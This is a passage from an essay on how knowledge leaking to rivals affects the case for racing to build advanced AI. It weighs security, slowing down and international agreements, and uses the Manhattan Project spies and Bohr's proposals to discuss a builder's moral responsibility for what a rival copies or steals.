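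In the basic version of this model, each state learns at its own pace regardless of what the other knows, so it also has no leakage. The result still suggests that stolen knowledge could have two opposite effects. It could calm a desperate rival by bringing it level with the leader, or it could make a rival with no hope of winning just capable enough to gamble. Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can lead states to deploy more dangerous versions, which offsets part of the safety gain. A leader that shares its safety methods with a rival may therefore reduce the total risk by less than the methods would on their own.

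Some experimental evidence supports the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately but added to the risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

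Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but this finding was exploratory, and its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis accounted for each player's first choice. The data supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The best-supported result was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. In this game, too, one player's progress never helped the other.

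Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily, but more slowly than the companies' top speed. Once the more advanced company passes the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

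If that risk is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and evenly matched companies act safely because each has too much to lose. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. So even selfish companies sometimes have reason to hold back, which counts against the claim that a rival will always press ahead.

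In the basic model, a company's ability is the sum of its own past work. Its profits grow at a rate α as its ability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's ability rises. If a share s of each advance also reached the rival, the company's gain from advancing would fall from α to α − sβ. Leakage would make racing less profitable, but progress would still be profitable because Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β.

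They also find that slowing down is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models for a while, since a company can then build a larger lead before its competitor responds. Information makes a race more dangerous in the 2013 model because teams there choose their precautions once, while these companies can watch each other and react. A company that wants to hold back without being overtaken needs to know how capable its competitor's models are, but not how they were made. A leader can therefore, in principle, reveal what its models can do while keeping its methods secret.

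Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include leakage in words rather than equations. Besides the theft of weights, they cite distillation as a reason catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. They also doubt that a small advantage would let a country dominate its rivals. A country at level 30 on some scale of AI capability might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. If competitors can always copy the leader, it may never get far enough ahead to dominate them.

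They then revise the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma. If both countries race, each now gets 1 instead of 2, because of the risk of catastrophe. A country that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, because it may not achieve a decisive lead. Against a country that holds back, racing and holding back now both give 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But against a country that races, racing is still better than holding back, by 1 to 0, so with these payoffs racing is never the worse choice.

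Racing's remaining advantage comes from leaving that 0 unchanged, but a country that can copy the winner gets something. If copying raised its payoff above 1, holding back would become the better response to a country that races. Accounting for leakage on both sides would therefore strengthen Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing, though it would also tempt each country to let the other pay for the research and take the risk of going first.

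They take no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race whatever happens, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. An opponent that depends on the leader's work would also be less able to race if the leader held back.

### What defenders of racing can reply

A defender of racing can accept that leaks keep the lead short but argue that a short lead is enough. If AI systems take over AI research, models built a few months apart could differ greatly in ability. The leader might use those months to secure its position permanently, after which nothing the rival copied would matter.

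The prospect of a decisive lead is a good reason to want to be first, but a weaker reason to hurry if the rival depends on the leader's work. Suppose a lead of k years is decisive, and a fully dependent rival finishes d years after the leader, whether the leader finishes in year 3 or year 6. If d is greater than k, the leader wins without rushing, and if d is less than k, rushing doesn't help. Speed matters only to the extent that the rival is independent, or if working faster somehow makes the leader harder to copy.

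The nuclear record offers little support for the idea that a lead is decisive. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. AI may be different, because it could speed up its own development in a way that bombs could not, so a small lead might decide the outcome. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a slight advantage greatly improves the chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived, but point out that mere fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

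Another reply is that a third party may lead instead. In the example, stopping delayed the dependent rival from year 5 to year 8. Now suppose a second company would reach the goal in year 4.5 and leak just as much, so the rival could copy it and finish in year 5.5. By stopping, the first company would delay the rival by half a year instead of three years, and it would give up any influence over how the leading models are built.

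For a single AI company, this is probably the strongest reply, since several American developers are within months of one another. It applies less well to a whole country or to a group of companies that stop together. It also assumes that the second company does not depend on the first. If they learn from each other's products, research and former employees, the second would finish later than year 4.5 once the first stopped.

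Roger Dearnaley gives a numerical version of this reply in a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose Anthropic believes the chance that things go well is about 80% if it develops AI quickly, but 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet, as long as the 60% stays fixed. If Anthropic's absence slowed the other companies, and the extra time raised their chance above 80%, stopping would be the better choice. That is a large improvement to expect from the absence of one company among several, so the reply still holds, but its strength depends on how much the others rely on Anthropic.

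Defenders can also point out that better security could lengthen d and let the leader keep what it builds. In the example, raising d from one year to two adds a year of lead, which speeding up could not do. Once d exceeds N − L, here four years, copying no longer helps the rival, and each year of speed-up adds a year of lead. Good security therefore restores much of the race argument.

It is unclear how far security can lengthen d. If the spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years, perfect secrecy inside the Manhattan Project would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. AI developers have less room for secrecy because they sell access to their models.

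The remaining reply is that a strong rival needs little help, which may be true of the Chinese developers. Such a rival takes away most of the leader's room to slow down. If the rival in the example could finish alone in year 5.5 instead of year 8, the leader could slow down by only half a year before it began to lose its lead.

A rival's ability to do without the leader's work does not automatically make speed worthwhile. If the leader finishes in year 3 and the rival can still catch up within a year, the lead remains one year. Speeding up is worthwhile when the rival actually makes little use of the leader's work. For Chinese AI, the evidence suggests some dependence but not a great deal. If half of any American speed-up passed to Chinese developers, the United States would keep six months of lead for every year it gained, and the argument for racing would be about half as strong. The true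 share could be well above or below half.

### Security, slowing down and agreed limits

Given these replies, the leader has to choose whether to put security or speed first. Security has the clear advantage that it helps against a dependent rival and does little harm against an independent one, provided it does not take too long. In the example, a leader that spends an extra year on security and doubles d finishes in year 5, two years ahead of a dependent rival but tied with an independent one. Speeding up first and adding security later is the worse order, because a dependent rival can copy the most advanced work while it is still poorly guarded.

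Anthropic made such a choice in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

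Suppose that a theft of the weights would wipe out a lead of six to twelve months. If the delay for security work did shorten that lead by six weeks, or 12% to 23%, the work would have to lower the chance of such a theft by 12 to 23 percentage points to save as much lead, on average, as it lost. That is a demanding standard, although this rough calculation ignores any benefit from better alignment.

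But the delay may set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that when the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put the delay into its model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed. With a three-day setback, the security work would have to lower the chance of theft by only one or two percentage points to justify the delay.

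The estimate therefore suggests that the delay improved security with little lost progress, but was almost worthless as a way of slowing down. It comes from a single model of how AI progress will unfold, and outsiders cannot easily check what Anthropic gave up. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay set Anthropic back even less than the forecasters assumed, though the better security would still be worth having.

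#### Slowing down

Slowing down works best against a dependent rival, because the rival slows down too. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version alone. According to Lifland, the 60-to-90-day period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

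Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found similar delays to superintelligence, of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock compare these delays with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September, and conclude that his current proposals would not provide it. Both calculations use the same forecasting model, so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right.

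The American lead that Amodei describes is long enough to allow a delay of a few months even if Chinese developers did not slow down at all, but it allows a delay of years only if China depends heavily on American work. Lifland and the rest of the AI Futures Project think making the risks very small would take many years, so they want a pause in AI research followed by negotiations with China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, they would want the United States to resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

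In the simple model, the slowest safe date for the leader to finish is N − d if it wants to keep its whole lead, or just before N if it only wants to be first. But nobody knows N, the year the rival could finish alone. A leader that believes N is 8 and plans to finish in year 7 will lose by a year if the rival could finish alone in year 6. Nearly all the American forecasters of the 1940s expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. A leader that slows down because of such a forecast needs a margin for error and some way of noticing that the rival is moving faster than expected.

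#### Agreeing on limits

An agreement would remove the need to guess, if each side could check that the other was keeping it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider verification and enforcement central to any agreement and name severe economic sanctions as one possible penalty.

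Dependence makes one side of such an agreement easier to police. A dependent rival that broke it could no longer draw on new work by the leader. In the example, the rival would finish in year 8 instead of year 5, so inspectors would have three more years to catch it. The leader would be the more dangerous cheat, since it could finish in year 4 without help. The rival would therefore have good reason to demand inspections of the leader, and the leader would have to allow them without revealing its methods.

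The leader can also bargain with its knowledge. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyze a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites. Stafford and Trager find that states can sometimes keep such a pact without outside enforcement. When being ahead is very valuable, though, the pact works only if the gap between the states is neither too large nor too small.

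When a leader shares knowledge with a rival under a pact, it chooses what to hand over, which it cannot do when the rival steals. It still has to judge what the shared knowledge could help the rival do later. For example, information from Atoms for Peace helped Livermore's young physicists design a bomb.

If states can't reach an agreement, some writers suggest they could hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might work for a while but risks military escalation. It would also become less effective as better chips and training methods spread, because a rival could eventually pass the old frontier without a data center large enough to be an obvious target.

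## Responsibility for what a rival takes

If a leader's work lets a rival build a weapon three years sooner, the leader has helped to cause whatever the rival does with it in those years. That doesn't settle whether the leader is also to blame, especially if the rival stole the work. The leader can argue that someone else would have built the technology anyway, or that the rival chose to steal it.

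### Someone else would have done it

British public figures have defended arms sales by claiming that someone else would sell the weapons anyway. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, cites the former foreign secretary Philip Hammond and a remark that Prince Charles allegedly made about a Dubai arms fair. The best-known philosophical discussion of this kind of argument is Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. A hired killer could offer the same excuse, but it is hard to refute if you judge acts by their consequences, as Glover does, because the consequences seem the same either way.

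Glover rejects the common reply that asks what would happen if everyone did the same. A fair version of the question would ask what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally able replacement was waiting, and again nothing would change. Ignoring how others will behave can also be disastrous. A state might disarm because the world would be better if all states did, and then face destruction as the only one that had. In *What We Together Do*, Derek Parfit (1988) withdrew his earlier claim that people should sometimes consider the effects of what they do together. On his later view, the case against a company joining a race depends on what its own entry changes.

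Glover prefers to look harder for differences that refusing the job would make. A scientist who refuses can do more useful research instead, while the other applicants probably would not have chosen their work for its usefulness. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues. Glover uses the term "spirals" for effects that reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A laboratory that joins a race may start a spiral by persuading the next to join. He admits that nobody can say in advance where a spiral begins, and that side effects do not always determine whether a scientist should refuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job may have little reason to do so.

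People on large projects can also say that their share is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The bandits then decide to take one bean from each of 100 plates instead, so that no bandit noticeably harms any villager. The villagers still go hungry, and each bandit is still responsible for one lunch. By this reasoning, an engineer among the thousands at Oak Ridge was responsible for a small share of the result.

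Other philosophers object that consequences are not all that matters. Bernard Williams imagined George, who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job making them. George knows that if he refuses, a more zealous candidate will get the job. Williams thought George's convictions still gave him a strong reason to refuse. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) applies this to AI developers who say that others would build the same model and do it worse, and argues that it matters "whether we are the ones building the bad model". Glover thinks such refusals can put a person's own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. That is a serious objection if refusing would let something worse happen, as proponents of the race argument claim.

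Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that the arms dealer's excuse fails for a different reason. The dealer could justify a sale by the sales it prevents only if he made it in order to prevent them, and arms dealers plainly do not. AI developers who say they build AI to keep worse actors from leading do offer the right kind of reason, so their case depends on whether they mean it and whether the facts support it.

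MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, argues that it can be right to take a morally controversial job and give away much of the salary, particularly if a replacement would do at least as much harm, though he excludes jobs such as contract killing. His example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. In all these cases, someone else is already available to do the job.

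### A replacement who needs the first builder

The other applicants in Glover's example do not need the scientist's help. Suppose instead that the only other candidate learned the work from the scientist's stolen notebooks. If the scientist had never started, that candidate could not have done the job, so the excuse that someone else would have done it fails.

When a rival depends only partly on the leader's work, the leader can still partly excuse itself by saying that the rival would have built the technology anyway. In the previous section's example, the rival finished in year 5 by copying but could have finished alone in year 8. The leader can use this excuse for year 8 onward, but it is still partly responsible for the three years before that.

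The excuse also becomes more plausible over time, because once a rival has copied the technology, the builder can truthfully say that stopping would no longer keep it from the rival. That may justify continuing, but it does not excuse having started if the builder could have foreseen the copying.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises a similar problem with a thought experiment about OpenMind, an imaginary company leading a race to create digital emulations of human brains. If every company justifies mistreating its emulations by pointing to its competitors, the companies create the competition they fear. The paper argues that OpenMind, as the front runner, has a special burden not to contribute to a dangerous race. Copying by rivals strengthens that argument, because the front runner's work is the most useful to them.

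A weapon may also outlast a good reason for building it. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* points out that an inventor may be justified in designing a weapon to stop an aggressor, but that others can later use the design for unjustifiable harm. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its copy of their design four years after Germany's defeat.

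### The thief's choice and what the builder could foresee

Even a builder who made a rival's success possible can say that the thief acted freely. Lawyers call a new act that comes between a person's conduct and the harm a *novus actus interveniens*, which the legal philosopher Gardner describes as an abnormal action or event. He also distinguishes principals, who commit a wrong themselves, from accomplices, who contribute to it through someone else's act. A parent who leaves a small child locked up without food kills the child, while one who fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child may be an accomplice but is not the killer. Similarly, a builder whose design a spy steals is not the principal in the theft or in whatever the rival does next.

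But Gardner does not think that one person's free choice clears everyone else of responsibility. Someone who hires a killer helps to cause the death, even though the killer could have refused. Gardner thinks that failing to prevent a wrong often does not make a person an accomplice, mainly because people are usually better placed to control their own conduct than anyone else's. This reason excuses a builder less than most people, since few others are better placed to guard its secrets.

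Judges have had to decide when a careless person is liable for what others freely did. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from their camp on an English island and damaged a yacht while the officers in charge slept. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable, because the officers should have expected this kind of damage. In an American case of 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed that it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

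In an example with invented numbers, a theft would do 100 units of harm, counting only harm the rival could not have done without it. Better security costs 10 units and halves the chance of theft.

| | Builder who knows theft is likely | Builder who could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft on the available evidence | 60% | 2% |
| Chance with better security | 30% | 1% |
| Expected harm that security prevents | 30 | 1 |
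| Cost of security | 10 | 10 |
| Negligent to go without it? | Yes | No |

If two builders do not pay for security and only one of them expects theft, only that one is negligent, even if both suffer the same theft with the same results.

That builder is still partly responsible after paying for security, because a 30% chance of theft remains, or 30 units of expected harm. If the project's benefits are worth 35 units, the balance is 35 − 10 − 30 = −5, so it is better not to build. The builder with no reason to expect theft can skip the security and expect 35 − 2 = 33. A builder who can foresee theft therefore has to count the rival's gains against the project.

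The wartime U.S. Army fell between these two builders. It had no good reason to suspect Hall, but the FBI had already found project scientists in contact with Soviet agents, so spying in general was foreseeable. Khan's Dutch employer had less excuse, because it let him take classified reports home. AI developers can foresee copying, since they have published accounts of rivals copying their models. They are not negligent if they take reasonable precautions, but they have to consider copying when they decide what to build.

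### The reasons Hall and Fuchs gave

Hall and Fuchs did not think of Soviet gains as a harm. In October 1944 Hall explained himself to "Beck", Soviet intelligence's name for a war correspondent at the newspaper Russian Voice. Beck's report of the conversation is in the Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated*. When Beck asked why he should reveal American secrets, Hall answered that the Soviet Union was "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". Since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, he wanted the Soviet Union to know about it and keep up with the work, because those countries might otherwise blackmail the Soviet Union at a peace conference.

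In a statement published in 1997, Hall gave a less partisan reason, suggesting that atomic war might otherwise have followed, perhaps with an attack on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. He accepted the charge of having changed history if he had helped to prevent that, though he called such talk hypothetical. Wellerstein suspects that the older Hall was rationalizing, since the balance of power was an easier reason to give in 1997 than in 1944. Beck's report shows that Hall did worry about the balance at the time but also favored one side.

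Beck's report also contradicts Hall's later claim that he had at first meant only to reveal the bomb's existence. Hall brought Beck a written account of the work and offered to send news of the experiments. Beck was writing from memory for his superiors, so he may not have recorded Hall's exact words, but he had no obvious reason to invent the argument.

In his confession of 27 January 1950, Fuchs talked more about trust in the Soviet Union than about the balance of power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) quotes him as having "complete confidence in Russian policy" when he began spying. He also believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight to the death. After the war he came to disapprove of many Soviet actions, but he still expected the country to build a new world and hoped one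 day to tell its leaders what they were doing wrong. In a passage Wellerstein quotes, Fuchs described dividing his mind into two compartments, one of them for friendship, and called this "controlled schizophrenia".

Fuchs judged some of his disclosures more harshly than others. In the extract published by The National Archives, he called revealing the principle of the plutonium bomb's design "the worst I have done", and he said that at Harwell he began to select what he passed on. When he confessed, he hoped to keep his job, so he had a reason to sound repentant. According to *Spies*, he later told KGB officers in Moscow that bourgeois ideas had misled him.

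### Whether an earlier Soviet bomb made war less likely

Defenders of the spies argue that a Soviet bomb deterred the United States from using its own. There were reasons to fear an American attack. In late 1949 David Lilienthal of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote in his diary that some military officers thought war was inevitable. He summed up the view of the chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee as "blow them off the face of the earth, quick". Even Groves wrote in 1961 that the threat of one-sided atomic war would pass only when each great power had a full arsenal. According to The Nation, American planners were preparing a preemptive attack with the hundreds of bombs they would have by 1951, and the early Soviet test thwarted them.

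But military staffs plan for wars that their governments do not intend to start. Soviet forces had no bombs ready in mid-1950, so the 1949 test would have been a weak deterrent to a president determined to attack. The Los Alamos physicist Robert Serber told the Federation of American Scientists that people who feared such an attack "did not understand America".

The spies also saved the Soviet program too little time to deserve much credit for the long peace. If the Soviet Union would have had a bomb a year or two later anyway, the spies prevented at most a war in that interval. The later decades without nuclear war depended on arsenals that the Soviet Union would have built without the spies' help. That reduces their credit for the peace as much as it reduces their blame for the arms race.

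The spies also helped Stalin get the bomb. Hall was badly wrong to believe that only the Soviet Union could be trusted, since its government used prisoners to build its plutonium plant. If the bomb encouraged Stalin to approve the invasion of South Korea, which is doubtful, the spies helped cause the Korean War.

One could object to Hall's decision even if it had made war less likely. Jeremy Stone, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists newsletter, calls such spying "arrogation", meaning that a few scientists made a choice that belonged to their fellow citizens. He accuses Edward Teller of the same thing for exaggerating and for misleading officials to get the hydrogen bomb built.

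The danger grows with the number of people who can act alone. Suppose 100 scientists each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that passing on a secret would do good. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one passes it on is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. This is only an illustration, since real colleagues influence one another. But the physicist Martin Deutsch recalled that most people at Los Alamos thought someone should tell the Russians that the bomb existed. It took only a few people to give them the design. The officials who kept the secret were not very accountable, since they hid the project from most of Congress, but that was a reason to tell more Americans rather than to tell Moscow in secret.

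The Nation, which is sympathetic to Hall, says he assumed a standoff would lead to a ban on nuclear weapons, but a costly arms race followed. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, called it a "miracle" that the world got through 50 years without nuclear war. If he was right, the peace depended a good deal on luck and is poor evidence of Hall's foresight.

A scientist who objected to the bomb could also leave. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Groves told Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left on the grounds that Germany was not going to get a bomb, but the authorities did not let him tell his colleagues why. His departure had little effect on the project, but he passed no secrets to the Soviets.

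### Bohr and the Franck Report

Niels Bohr also feared a nuclear arms race, but he took his concerns to the Allied leaders. In 1944 he urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviet government about the project before the bomb was ready, as a step toward international control. He did not propose handing over technical details. That September, a month before Hall went looking for a Soviet agent, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and ordered inquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing.

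In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent the War Department the Franck Report. They predicted, much more accurately than Groves did, that Soviet scientists could repeat the American work within a few years, however strict the secrecy. They also warned that cornering the uranium supply would not prevent an arms race. They thought only an international agreement could prevent one, and that it would require trust. They therefore opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb first in an uninhabited place, before representatives of many countries. Like Bohr, they did not suggest publishing the design.

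Bohr wanted to reveal that work on a bomb was going on, which is roughly what Fuchs said he had first meant to reveal. But a government that discloses its work openly can withhold the design, ask for inspections in return and stop if the other side refuses. Fuchs and Hall gave the design away without conditions. Because Washington did not know this, it also kept planning for a longer monopoly than it otherwise would have.

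Bohr's proposal might well have failed. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so he would have learned little from an official announcement except that his allies were willing to admit it. United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy broke down in the late 1940s. But if the monopoly was going to be short anyway, the United States had little to lose by trying openness. The same forecast weakens the case for spying, because Hall and Fuchs had less reason to give Stalin the design if the monopoly would soon have ended without their help.
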